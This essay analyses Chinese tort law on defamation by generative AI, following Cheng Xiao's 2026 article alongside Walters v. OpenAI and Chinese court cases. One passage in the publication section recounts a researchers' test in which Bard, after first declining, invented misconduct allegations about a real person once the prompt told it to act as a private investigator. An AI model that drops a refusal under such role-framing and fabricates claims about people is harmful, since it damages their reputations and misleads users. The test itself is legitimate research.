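# Cheng Xiao on tort liability for harms caused by generative AI services

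## Cheng Xiao and the Chinese law he applies

If a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named person committed a crime, that person may want compensation. Tort law, the part of private law that deals with wrongful harm, determines who has to pay it. Cheng Xiao (程啸), a professor of law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that under Chinese law the false statement is the act of the company that provides the chatbot, so the company cannot rely on the rules that protect internet platforms from liability for their users' posts. In his view, the company owes damages only if it was at fault, meaning that it acted intentionally or negligently.

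Cheng makes the argument in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), an article on tort liability for harm to reputation caused by generative AI. In one of his examples, a user named Zhang asks a chatbot whether the actor Li was punished for tax evasion, and the chatbot invents a punishment. In a similar real case, the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely reported that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial.

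Cheng separates such cases from those in which the user intends to do harm. His Chinese example of the latter is a judgment of the Beijing Internet Court, one of the country's specialised courts for online disputes. The defendant used an AI program to turn another person's profile photograph into bare-breasted cartoon images and posted one in a WeChat group they both belonged to. The court treated the program as a tool and held the defendant responsible. Zhang, by contrast, only asked a question. If anyone is to compensate Li for the answer, the obvious candidate is the provider, the organisation or person that offers the service to the public.

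### Cheng's work

Cheng worked on general tort law before turning to AI. According to his Tsinghua University School of Law faculty profile, *CHENG Xiao* (2020), he received his doctorate from Renmin University in 2003 and sat on the committee that drafted China's Tort Liability Law from September 2006 to January 2010. The legislature later incorporated that statute into the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021 and contains the rules he now applies to chatbots.

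His books include *Fundamental Theories of China Tort Law* (2007) and the treatise *Law of Tort Liability*, which reached its third edition in 2021. He also wrote *人格权研究* (2022), a study of personality rights, the rights that protect things such as a person's name, likeness, privacy and reputation. In 2006 he published an article on the development of fault liability in modern society. Tsinghua's law school posted his paper *The Relationship Between Protection And Utilization of Personal Information* in June 2020.

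The main text on liability for AI is the reputation article, published on 15 March 2026 in the journal *Caijing Faxue* (*Law and Economy*). It is part of a key project of China's National Social Science Fund, "Research on Tort Liability for Artificial Intelligence" (number 25AFX006). Chinese scholars had already written a fair amount on fault, damage and causation in AI cases, but Cheng had seen nothing devoted to reputation. He covers whether the output is the provider's act, when it injures reputation, and how a court should judge the provider's fault. He says he will cover causation and damage in a separate article.

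Cheng has also commented on a Chinese case about a hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or has no basis in any source. A chatbot had invented a campus of a real university, and the user sued the developer. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). In Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, a news report from the month after the ruling, Cheng called the judgment important guidance for later cases. He said platforms should warn users clearly about the limits of AI output and keep improving its accuracy, and courts should judge a provider's care partly by how far the content could affect users' rights. These brief remarks to a reporter are much weaker evidence of his position than his article, but both make liability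 depend on how careful the provider was.

### The rules in the Civil Code

The Civil Code has no liability rule written for generative AI. Lawyers therefore have to judge chatbots by rules written for other things, and most of the disagreement is about which rule fits.

Tort liability generally requires fault. Under the first paragraph of Article 1165, a person who through fault infringes another's civil rights or interests, and so causes harm, is liable in tort. Fault covers intention and negligence. Cheng describes negligence as failing to pay attention to a harmful result when the defendant should and could have done so. The injured person must prove fault unless a statute presumes it, in which case the second paragraph of the article requires the defendant to disprove it. Fault is required only for compensation. Under Article 995, a person whose reputation is under attack can, without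 proving fault or damage, demand that the attack stop, so Li could require the provider to stop the false output even if the provider was not at fault.

Under the product liability rule in Article 1202, a producer is liable when a defect in its product harms someone, and the injured person does not have to show that the producer was careless. The dispute is instead about whether the product had a defect and whether that defect caused the harm. In a chatbot case, a court would first have to decide whether the generated text, or the system that generated it, is a product.

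Articles 1195 to 1197 govern internet companies whose users commit wrongs through their services. Suppose someone posts a defamatory video on a video site. Under the notice rule (Articles 1195 and 1196), the victim can notify the site and supply preliminary evidence, and the site must then pass the notice on to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting or blocking the video. If it doesn't do so in time, it is liable together with the user for the additional harm caused by the delay. The user can respond with a declaration that there was no infringement. Under the knowledge rule (Article 1197), a site that knew or should have known of the wrong and did nothing is jointly liable with the user, whether or not anyone sent a notice. Outside these two situations, the site is in principle not liable for what its users do. According to Cheng, the legislators borrowed this scheme from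 the United States and elsewhere to avoid holding back the industry by requiring internet companies to check everything.

Cheng reserves this protection for technical service providers, which transmit, store, search or link to content that others have supplied and take no part in making it. A content service provider, such as a news site that publishes its own articles, is liable for that content as its own act, under the ordinary rule of fault. Cheng accepts that nearly all generative AI reaches its users as an internet service, the exception being a system that an organisation installs locally for its own staff. Chinese scholars disagree about whether companies offering such internet services are technical or content service providers.

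Article 1024 prohibits injuring another person's reputation by insult, defamation or similar means. It defines reputation as the social evaluation of a person's character, standing, talent and credit, so hurt feelings alone are not enough. Article 1025 protects news reporting and similar commentary in the public interest, unless the publisher fabricates or distorts facts, fails to make a reasonable check of seriously untrue material supplied by others, or uses insulting language. Article 1026 lists what a court should consider in deciding whether a check was reasonable, including the source's credibility and the cost of verification. The legislators had journalists in mind, but Cheng also applies these provisions to AI companies, where they have the most effect when a chatbot searches the web and reports what it finds.

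### The 2023 Interim Measures

Besides the Civil Code, China has regulations aimed directly at AI companies. The central one is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The Measures cover services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers such a service, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. A start-up that puts its own chat window on a model licensed from another company is therefore a provider, even though it did not build the model. This matters for liability because such a firm has much less influence over what the model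 learned than the model's developer does.

Providers' duties begin before the service has any users. Under Article 7, providers must handle training data lawfully and take effective measures to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 covers labelling, which means attaching tags or judgments to the examples a model learns from. Providers must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, check samples of the labels for accuracy, and supervise the labellers.

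Article 4 sets general obligations for anyone who provides or uses the service. They must not generate content that the law prohibits, including false and harmful information, and they must respect the rights of others, including reputation. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report to the authorities. A provider that finds someone using the service for unlawful purposes must act against that user, for instance with a warning or suspension. Article 15 requires providers to run an easy-to-find complaints channel, publish how and how quickly they handle complaints, and report back on the result. Cheng cites this article for cases where a chatbot makes a harmless error about someone, such as calling a full professor an associate professor. That person has no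 claim for defamation but can ask for a correction.

Most of these duties require the provider to take certain steps rather than guarantee a result. Sixth Tone likewise reports that, under Chinese regulation in general, providers must review and remove prohibited or harmful content but need not guarantee that everything a model generates is accurate. A false sentence about Li therefore does not by itself prove that the provider neglected its duties on training data or labelling.

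The Measures are administrative rules, which rank below statutes, and regulators enforce them with penalties. They set no standard for when a provider owes damages to an injured person, but a judge deciding whether a provider was negligent can consider what regulators required of it. Cheng goes further and would treat the breach of a duty meant to keep output truthful as negligence in itself. That rule is his reading of how the Measures and the Civil Code fit together, and it does not appear in the Measures.

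In September 2026, six months after Cheng's article, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on how courts should handle disputes involving AI. Yi (2026), in *南京航空航天大学李宗辉：训练数据来源是判定AI侵权重要标尺*, reports that when AI output infringes a copyright, courts are to weigh the type of service, the character of the industry, the source of the training data and other factors, and then reasonably determine the responsibility of developers, providers and users. This copyright clause gives judges considerable discretion. Like the Measures, it recognizes that the developer and the provider may be different parties, and it does not assign the provider to a specific Civil Code category.

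### Speaker, intermediary or maker of a product

Three ways of classifying the provider compete, and Li's prospects differ under each.

Cheng treats the provider as a speaker and the chatbot's answer as the provider's own conduct, because the provider controls the technology and has legal duties over its output. Li can therefore sue the provider directly under Article 1165 without first sending notice, but has to prove that the provider was at fault. If the provider met its legal duties and did what was technically possible at the time to prevent such errors, Li gets nothing. Some scholars who also treat the answer as the provider's own conduct would presume fault and leave the provider to disprove it.

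Others treat the provider as an intermediary. Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, defends this view for copyright in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025). He concedes that a generative AI platform differs from a storage or search service in where its content comes from, how the content arises and how people use it. But Chinese courts have usually applied the rules for storage services to new kinds of internet service by analogy, and he thinks they should do so again. He also adapts the necessary measures, some of which a platform would take in advance and others afterwards. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, these measures could include changing the model's relevant parameters. After a valid notice, the platform would also have to label the parts of the infringing content that involve someone else's work. Li's case is outside Xiong's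 subject, but if this approach were applied to it, harm done before the notice would normally go uncompensated unless the provider knew or should have known of the problem. The approach would also fit the wording of the Civil Code badly, because the notice and knowledge rules make a company liable alongside a user who has committed a wrong, and Zhang, who only asked a question, has committed none.

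The remaining possibility is to treat the provider as the maker of a product. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, an article on reforming product liability for AI, argues that a product need not be tangible and that an AI system's output can qualify. It proposes distinguishing AI products from AI services type by type and revising the Product Quality Law in step with a future AI statute. If a chatbot's answers counted as a product, Li would have to prove a defect but not carelessness, and a provider that had taken every reasonable precaution could still have to pay damages. The Hangzhou court instead classified the output about the invented campus as a service. Cheng's article applies fault-based liability and does not discuss product liability.

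## Is the output the act of the provider, the user or the AI?

If a chatbot answers Zhang's question by inventing a tax punishment for the actor Li, the party held responsible could be Zhang, the company that runs the service, or the AI system itself. Cheng rules out the AI first, although the idea of making machines liable for their own wrongs has had some support. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Several Chinese scholars have also argued for giving AI some form of legal personality.

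Cheng compares AI with the two kinds of person that the law already recognises, human beings and companies. Human beings are persons because of what they are, and he thinks that current AI, though fairly autonomous, is still far from having a human's general ability to understand and learn, let alone a mind. That premise could weaken as the technology changes. Companies are persons because it is useful to treat them that way in law. A company has property from which damages can be paid, and the law has a way of determining what it intends, but an AI system has neither property nor a will that the law can recognise. A claimant who won a judgment against an AI system would therefore collect nothing, and the court would still have to find a person behind it.

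Cheng's argument concerns present law, and he words his conclusion to allow for the possibility that a legislature could give an AI system its own fund, much as a company has capital. He concludes that as long as people create AI, or at least decide to use it, and it owns nothing, its conduct belongs to some person or organisation that the law already recognises. He then identifies the provider as that party. But Zhang, the user, also has property and a will, and the sentence would not exist without his question. To attribute the answer to the provider rather than Zhang, Cheng needs a reason to think that the provider contributed something to it that the user did not.

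### Control over the output

Cheng finds that reason in the data, the algorithm and the model. If labellers work inaccurately or bring in their own prejudices about sex or ethnicity, a model trained on their labels tends to carry a risk of harming people. The training algorithm extracts statistical patterns from the data, and the finished model uses them to generate text. In a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, an attention mechanism scores how strongly the elements of a text relate to one another and turns the scores into weights. The developer does not intervene in individual answers, but in Cheng's account it has set in advance the probability rules that govern them all, so each answer is the joint product of those rules and the user's prompt.

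A technical service provider plays no such part in the content it carries. Zhang only asked a question about Li, and the system generated the statement about punishment.

Cheng also argues from the provider's legal duties. Besides the Interim Measures, he cites the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce systemic risks. He also cites China's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning the technical generation or alteration of text, images, audio and video. Under Article 10 of those rules, a provider must review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, by technical or manual means, and keep a library of features for recognising unlawful content. Cheng concludes that because the provider has this much control and a duty to prevent false and harmful content, the output is the provider's own act. He therefore applies Article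 1165 rather than the notice and knowledge rules.

The argument from control is stronger than the argument from duties. A duty to prevent something does not make it one's own act. The notice rule, for example, puts duties on video sites, but posting a video is still the user's act. However, most of Cheng's examples of control concern the developer. If a start-up rents its model, the argument that the output is the start-up's own act rests mainly on the duties, plus whatever influence the firm has through its own instructions and filters.

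### The case for intermediary rules

Among the scholars Cheng discusses, Zhou Xuefeng holds a view close to his own. In Cheng's summary, Zhou regards text generated by a large language model as information created and published by the provider, not the user. Yao Zhiwei reaches a similar conclusion about AI search. An ordinary search engine returns links, whereas an AI search service returns an answer, and the model processes even the parts that come from other websites. Yao regards this as editing, which takes the service outside the category of technical service provider.

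Xu Wei, of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, disagreed in 2023. According to Cheng, Xu argued that AI providers control their output less than content service providers do. A news site can read an article before publishing it, while a chatbot company does not know what a user will ask or what the model will reply. Xu added that Chinese legislation has very few rules on the tort liability of content service providers, so moving AI companies into that category would disturb the legal system for no good reason. The first objection is more serious than the second, which has little force against Cheng because he applies Article 1165 and so needs no special rules.

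A later article, Xu Wei's *On the Application of Notification Rule in the Scenario of Generative AI Infringement* (2024), gives the notice rule a different role. Cheng treats it as a shelter from liability that a company must qualify for, while Xu reads it as a rule that imposes liability, so it can apply to AI providers directly, without any analogy to storage services. Under Xu's proposal, the person complaining could identify the false content with screenshots or a record of the conversation, and need not be the person whose rights are at stake. Since there is often no post to delete, the provider's main duty would be to stop the model from generating the same content again. Xu would limit that duty in time and adjust it to the technology and the business model. If the content can no longer be reproduced, the provider would have to tell the person who complained.

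For copyright, Xiong argues more fully that the platform supplies no content of its own. It did not store the infringing picture beforehand or push it to anyone. It cannot decide which elements a picture will contain, since the same prompt can give different results. It shows the picture only to the user who requested it, who then decides whether to make it public. Xiong also notes that American courts stretched the rules for storage services to cover file-sharing, online marketplaces and video sites, and he thinks a legislature would probably get new rules wrong for a technology changing this fast. Stricter duties would also burden small companies most, because they cannot afford the filtering systems that large ones have.

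Some of this does not apply to reputational harm. The copyright at issue concerns making a work available to the public, so it matters that only one user sees the picture. In defamation, communication to a single third person can be enough, and showing the output on Zhang's screen would meet that requirement. Xiong's point that the platform cannot foresee its output applies equally to both.

Article 9 of the Interim Measures seems to contradict Xiong's position, since it states that providers bear the responsibility of producers of online information content. He replies that the Measures cannot determine who infringes a copyright because they are public law, written to protect security and the public interest. Cheng does not rely on Article 9, but his argument from duty draws on other articles of the Measures, so the same objection applies to it. Courts have also disagreed. Xiong reads a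 Guangzhou Internet Court judgment as treating an AI platform as a supplier of content, while the Hangzhou Internet Court asked whether a platform had culpably helped its user to infringe.

A third group of scholars would impose a duty of safety on the provider rather than fit it into either category. Yang Xianbin (2024), in *The Assumption and Limitation of Indirect Infringement Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Provider*, describes the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager. As a manager, it owes a duty of safety that includes reviewing content. If it breaches the duty, it normally owes supplementary liability, which means it pays what the direct wrongdoer does not, within limits set by its own fault, and can then recover the money from the wrongdoer. If it knew or should have known of the wrong, it is jointly liable and may owe punitive damages.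 Zhang Hongtao and Zhang Han (2024), in *生成式人工智能产品责任认定研究*, also reject the analogy with internet intermediaries and would borrow the safety duty that the law places on managers of public venues.

Yang's scheme suits cases where the user intended harm, because the person most to blame pays first. It fits Li's case poorly, because the provider could recover nothing from Zhang, who is innocent.

Others would keep but redesign the safe harbour, which protects providers that meet certain conditions. Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, propose one for copyright with separate conditions for training and output. At the output stage, a provider would have to handle complaints, remove duplicated works from its data, resist users' attempts to manipulate the model and filter works on request. Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026), in *Typological Reconstruction of Safe Harbor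 Rules for Generative AI Service Providers*, sort output by its relation to the prompt. They consider content that barely alters the user's input to carry a high risk of infringement, and would add duties to warn of the risk and block such content promptly. The debate has continued since Cheng's article, as theirs appeared four months later, in July 2026.

Cheng's survey of foreign law shows a similar division. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Louis Shaheen would extend this immunity to chatbots, arguing that they recombine third-party material in response to users. Eugene Volokh would not, because the program composes the defamatory words itself and immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley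 distinguish by design. In their view, a system that extracts passages from a source resembles a search engine and has a good chance of immunity, while a model that writes new text does not. The EU's Digital Services Act protects services that transmit, cache or host information. Some European scholars classify certain chatbots under it as search engines or as hosts of what users type, while others argue that a system that supplies the content itself cannot be a host. Jan Oster and Thorsten Hotz, writing on German law, treat the output as the operator's own, as Cheng does. None of this binds a Chinese court, but Volokh's point that the victim would have nobody to sue also applies to Li.

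### Before and after a complaint

The classification can greatly affect how much the provider owes, as an invented example shows. A chatbot falsely tells 40 users that a shopkeeper committed fraud. After the shopkeeper complains to the provider, 10 more users receive the same claim. All 50 asked in good faith. Suppose that a court would apply the notice rule even though no user has committed a wrong. The table gives the number of users whose exposure to the claim would make the provider liable for damages.

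| The provider's conduct | Notice rule | Cheng's view |
|---|---|---|
| Careful before the complaint, prompt afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Careful before, did nothing afterwards | 10 | 10 |
| Careless before, prompt afterwards | 0 | 50 |
| Careless before, did nothing afterwards | 10 | 50 |

"Careless" here means that the provider neglected something, such as checking its labels, and that this neglect caused the false claim. Even a provider that responds quickly may fail to protect the last 10 users, since a model can repeat the falsehood when a question is worded differently. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, an article on damages, accepts that a provider can take the necessary measures and still be unable to guarantee that the content will never return.

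The two approaches differ only when the provider was careless before anyone complained. Under the notice rule, the provider then owes nothing for the harm done by the first 40 answers. The knowledge rule could make the provider liable for that harm if the provider should have known about this particular claim, but that will be rare because, as Xu observes, a provider can foresee that its model will sometimes produce unlawful content but not any specific piece of it. Under Cheng's approach, the provider is liable for all 50 answers if the shopkeeper can prove the carelessness. Xu thinks providers are often not at fault before they receive notice. If they are seldom careless at that stage, or victims can seldom prove it, the dispute over classification will change few outcomes.

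A complaint still matters on Cheng's view, although he does not require one. One of his examples of intentional wrongdoing is a provider that knows or should know that its data or its model's design will lead to defamatory output and does nothing to stop or correct it. Once the shopkeeper has complained, the provider can hardly deny knowing. The complaint is then evidence of fault, and even a provider that had been careful risks liability. Xu agrees that ignoring a valid notice can amount to intention.

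### Users who set out to defame

Cheng holds users liable when they intend harm. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, write that users control how the prompt is worded, how the parameters are adjusted and where the system is used. A user who uses that control to humiliate someone has done more than ask a question.

The Beijing portrait case (2024, Jing 0491 Min Chu 21163) is an example, and China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* gives the facts in translation. The defendant posted an altered picture of the plaintiff in a photography group, ignored her repeated requests to stop, and sent her more by private message, including one of a figure with three arms. The court found that the group picture infringed her rights in her portrait and reputation, since other members could recognise her and had begun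 to make vulgar remarks. It also found that the private pictures violated her dignity, which Chinese law protects as a general personality right. The court ordered the defendant to apologise publicly and compensate her for emotional distress.

She sued only the user, so the court did not have to decide whether the company behind the software was liable. Cheng applies the first paragraph of Article 1169 to such a company, under which anyone who helps another person commit a tort is jointly liable. If a provider knows or should know that a user is generating insulting or defamatory content and does not intervene, it has supplied the tool for the wrong. The victim can then claim all her damages from either the provider or the user. An intermediary in the same position would be jointly liable under the knowledge rule, so Cheng and his opponents reach much the same result when the user is malicious.

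They reach that conclusion by different reasoning, and Cheng's creates a difficulty. If all output is the provider's own act, it is odd to describe the provider as merely assisting the user. The two claims could be reconciled if the user's wrong is ordering the picture and sending it to others, while the provider's act is generating it, though Cheng does not say this explicitly.

The same Beijing court came closer to Cheng's view of providers in a case he does not discuss. An accounting app let users create AI "companions", and many of them built one from a celebrity's name and photographs. The company sorted these characters by algorithm, recommended them to other users and had users upload material to make the conversations more lifelike. According to China IP Law Update, the court held that the company was no longer a neutral technical service provider and was liable as a content service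 provider, because its rules and algorithms had organised and encouraged the creation of the character. This supports the idea that designing a system can amount to taking part in its content. But the company had built a feature for imitating people and promoted the results, so it was much more involved than the provider of a general chatbot that gets a fact about Li wrong.

### Incomplete control

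Cheng's case for attributing the output to the provider relies heavily on the provider's control, but in discussing negligence he concedes that the provider cannot fully control what the system generates. The model has some autonomy, the answer depends on what the user types, and outsiders may have poisoned the training data. Xu Wei's 2023 objection seems to follow from these facts. If the provider has too little control to be negligent, it may also have too little for the output to count as its own act.

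Cheng answers that treating the output as the provider's act does not make the provider solely responsible for every consequence. A court still takes into account the user's conduct, interference by third parties and the limits of current technology when it considers fault, defences and the division of liability among several wrongdoers.

The reply removes the contradiction, because a provider can decide how the system composes its answers in general and still be unable to prevent a particular false sentence about Li. But the reply also shows that control alone cannot support Cheng's conclusion. A social media company has general control over the algorithm that selects posts for its users, and in *Force v. Facebook*, an American case in his survey, the court still regarded the posts as other people's information. Facebook arranged sentences that its users had written, whereas nobody had written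 the sentence about Li until the chatbot produced it. This distinction supports Cheng's conclusion better than the degree of control does. It also covers a start-up that rents its model, which offers the public new sentences under its own name even though it did not train the model.

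## When false output about a person is a legal wrong

Even if the sentence about Li is the provider's own act, it does not defame him until someone else learns of it. Cheng reasons that a falsehood known only to its author and its subject cannot lower the subject's reputation, because reputation is what other people think of a person. Lawyers call this requirement publication, though telling one other person is enough. In an interview with Lawfare, Eugene Volokh, an American law professor who opposes immunity for chatbot companies, gives the classic example of a letter warning someone about the person they are about to marry.

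### Who has to see the output

Cheng illustrates the rule with the tax question about Li. If Zhang asks the question, he is a third party, so the provider has published the false claim that Li was punished and owes Li damages if it was at fault. In practice, Li will rarely find out unless Zhang is a friend or relative who tells him.

If Zhang repeats the answer to others, online or in conversation, he makes a new publication. He is liable to Li if he knew or should have known that the claim was false, or if he passed it on without a reasonable check. Cheng points to the user agreement of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, under which users who publish output must verify it and clearly label it as AI-generated. A user who ignored such a term would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected him to check.

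If Li types in the question himself, nobody else has seen the answer, so in principle there is no publication. If he then spreads the answer, Cheng treats him as having deliberately caused his own harm, and the provider owes him nothing. That seems right for someone who circulates a falsehood in order to sue over it, but it is harsh on someone who shows the answer to an employer to deny it before the employer comes across it. Cheng does not discuss this second case.

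Cheng allows an exception where there is evidence that others already know of the false statement or have a considerable chance of obtaining it, such as when the plaintiff is a public figure who attracts wide attention. A famous actor like Li could well qualify, so he might be able to sue even over an answer that only he is known to have received. The rule would then protect providers mainly from claims by people whom few others look up.

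Cheng defends his rule against a view he attributes to Volokh and another American author, Khang-Christopher Duc Truong, that a court may infer that a public chatbot's false answer has reached third parties because anyone can ask it the same question. Volokh's position is narrower in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a blog post drawn from the draft of the article that Cheng cites. He answers people who think one-to-one replies are never published by pointing out that defamation law has always covered personal letters and telephone calls. In a footnote he accepts that a statement made only to the plaintiff cannot be libellous, so at least in the draft, he and Cheng agree about Li's own search. Volokh does argue that a statement can count as public when many people receive it at different times and in varying words, but he is discussing other torts, which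 require wide publicity, and he assumes that those people did receive it.

Cheng answers the argument from availability by saying that a chatbot gives different answers to different prompts, adjusts its behaviour as it processes data, and changes when developers revise it in response to feedback. One false answer is therefore weak evidence that anyone else received the same one. A test in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) supports the point about prompts. Google's chatbot Bard declined to say what Henderson was accused of, but when the query began with an instruction to be a great private investigator, it produced detailed false allegations of academic misconduct, with invented quotations.

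But a plaintiff can measure this variation. If Li's lawyer asks about the tax punishment in 50 fresh sessions and the chatbot invents it in 40, a court would have good reason to think that other users had received the same falsehood or soon would. Cheng's exception seems wide enough to admit such evidence, which would help an unknown shopkeeper as much as an actor. Fame alone is weaker evidence, because it shows that many people ask about Li but not that they get the same falsehood.

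### Walters v. OpenAI

Cheng uses the Walters case as an example of someone finding a falsehood about himself, and wrongly presumes that only Walters saw the output. The journalist Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, saw it first. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, Riehl asked ChatGPT on 3 May 2023 to summarise a press release and a legal complaint from the Second Amendment Foundation, and the answer contained the false embezzlement claim. Walters learned of it from Riehl, whom the Dallas Bar Association (2026) describes as his friend. The case therefore resembles Zhang asking about Li rather than Li asking about himself.

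Cheng also misattributes the ruling to the federal district court in Atlanta, which had sent the case back to state court, as Walters recounted in a brief filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). Neither error weakens Cheng's reasoning about publication, but the case does not support his rule on people who search for themselves.

In November 2023 OpenAI (2023) argued that there had been no publication, and that a journalist who knew Walters had deliberately misused the tool and spread a claim he knew to be false. The state court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in January 2024. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on 19 May 2025, but on other grounds. The law professor Eric Goldman sets out those grounds, with long quotations from her order, in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

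Cason held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it to state "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, and he had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. According to commentary from AEI, ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information about the period when the foundation filed its complaint. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was invented.

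She also found no fault by OpenAI. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in its position would have done. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was negligent, but she replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Because Walters was a public figure, with an audience of 1.2 million for each quarter-hour of his programme, American law also required him to prove "actual malice", meaning knowledge that a statement is false or reckless disregard for whether it is. His fame thus made his claim harder to win, whereas in Cheng's scheme fame makes publication easier to establish. Walters did not rebut the expert evidence about OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

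Cheng says that one third party is enough because that person's opinion of the victim has already fallen. This assumes that the third party believes the statement, but Riehl did not believe the accusation. Cheng also asks how an unbiased, average recipient without specialist knowledge could understand the statement, while Cason's ruling considered a reader with Riehl's experience and warnings. The two tests could give opposite results for the same sentence, because an ordinary user might believe an answer that an experienced journalist dismisses.

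The weight Cason gave to disclaimers could affect many other cases. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, such suits are pointless. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley had expected disclaimers to fail except in very specific circumstances. In their view, a warning helps the company only if it makes the user understand that the output is untrue, and many users dismiss warnings as boilerplate. They noted that OpenAI was advertising "Instant Answers" in an app store, and that lawyers had relied on citations invented by ChatGPT despite its warnings. An effective warning may also increase the liability of a user who repeats the claim, because the user knew it might be wrong.

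They also predicted that errors would become more surprising as they became rarer, so a standing disclaimer would give readers less reason to doubt any particular answer. American courts have had few chances to decide the matter. Most AI defamation suits have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, according to two American lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025).

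### Facts, opinions and fiction

Cheng separates statements of fact, which evidence can prove or disprove, from opinions, which express a personal judgement. "Li was punished for tax evasion" is a statement of fact. If it is substantially true, the provider has a defence to the reputation claim, however much it hurts Li. "Li is an overrated actor" is an opinion, which the provider can defend as fair comment if it is fair or honest and avoids insulting language, even if it is harsh. Cheng finds the same division in Article 1025, which deals with invented or unchecked facts separately from insulting words.

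Cheng argues that chatbots also inevitably express opinions, although they often present their answers as objective. People's judgements enter the model when they label data, design the algorithm and rank alternative answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer. This explains why output contains evaluations, but not whose honest opinion the provider would be defending, since the people who ranked answers may never have thought about Li. The truth defence is easier to apply, because a court can compare the sentence with Li's tax record without asking what anyone believed.

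A person has only a right to correction when a false statement of fact about them does not lower their standing, such as a wrong date for an award. Cheng bases this right on Article 46 of the Personal Information Protection Law and Article 15 of the Interim Measures. Correcting a model may take more than editing a record, so *A Normative Framework for Personal Information Utilization in Generative Artificial Intelligence* proposes better mechanisms for access, correction and reasonable deletion.

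The user's request can also determine whether the output states a fact at all. Cheng borrows four prompts about a man named Brian Lee from Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley:

1. The user asks what the chatbot can say about Lee.
2. The user asks what crimes Lee has committed.
3. The user asks for factual support for the argument that Lee committed robbery on the night of 25 March 2023.
4. The user asks for a story about a robbery committed by a person named Brian Lee.

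If the chatbot answers either of the first two questions by saying that Lee committed robbery, Cheng regards the answer as a false statement of fact. For the question about Lee's crimes, the American scholars say only that this is "likely". They do not explain their caution, but that question presupposes that Lee has committed crimes.

The request for a story is different because the user knows the result is fiction. The provider has not defamed Lee by supplying it. A user who forwards the story without saying it is fiction may be liable, but Cheng and the American scholars agree that the provider should not be.

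They all leave open how to treat the request for factual support. The model may be inventing details for what looks like creative writing, or supplying evidence for something the user believes. Under Cheng's average-recipient test, the answer would seem to count as fact, since someone who asks for factual support expects facts. The user's suspicion would still affect the assessment of damage, because he may already have thought badly of Lee. Cheng adds that chatbots increasingly adapt to a user's history and preferences, so a court may have to look beyond a single prompt. For example, a request that seems factual on its own could come in the middle of an hour spent writing a crime novel.

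### Privacy and personal information

Truth defeats Li's claim for injury to reputation, but Cheng notes that a true statement may still infringe privacy. For example, a chatbot could do so by accurately disclosing Li's medical history to Zhang. Xu Wei would find damage as soon as a chatbot generates someone's private information. He treats the information as publicly disclosed even though only one user sees the answer, because anyone could have had the same conversation. In his view, how often the chatbot disclosed it affects only the amount of damage. Cheng rejects this argument from availability for reputation, but it is more persuasive for privacy. A person has already lost some control over a secret when strangers can obtain it, whereas reputation suffers only when someone hears the claim and believes it.

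Personal information is a wider category than private information, and much of it is already public. Xu distinguishes cases by whether the information is lawfully public. If the person never made it public and nobody else lawfully did, a provider that generates it without consent infringes that person's rights. Xu also finds financial damage in this case, because the provider profits from the answer. If the information is lawfully public, the provider may normally repeat it within reasonable limits, unless it is sensitive or the person has clearly refused.

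The main advantage of personal information law for Li is the burden of proof. Under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, if the processing of personal information infringes someone's rights and causes damage, the processor is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. The processor is the organisation or person that decides why and how to process the information. A false sentence about Li's taxes is arguably also false personal information. If Article 69 covers it, Li would not have to find out what went wrong inside a company whose data and training methods he cannot see.

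In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), a professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, applies presumed fault in this way to liability for false personal information generated by AI. Zhu would presume fault where a personal information processor commits the infringement, but would otherwise require the victim to prove it. The burden of proof therefore depends on whether a chatbot company counts as a processor of what its model generates about people.

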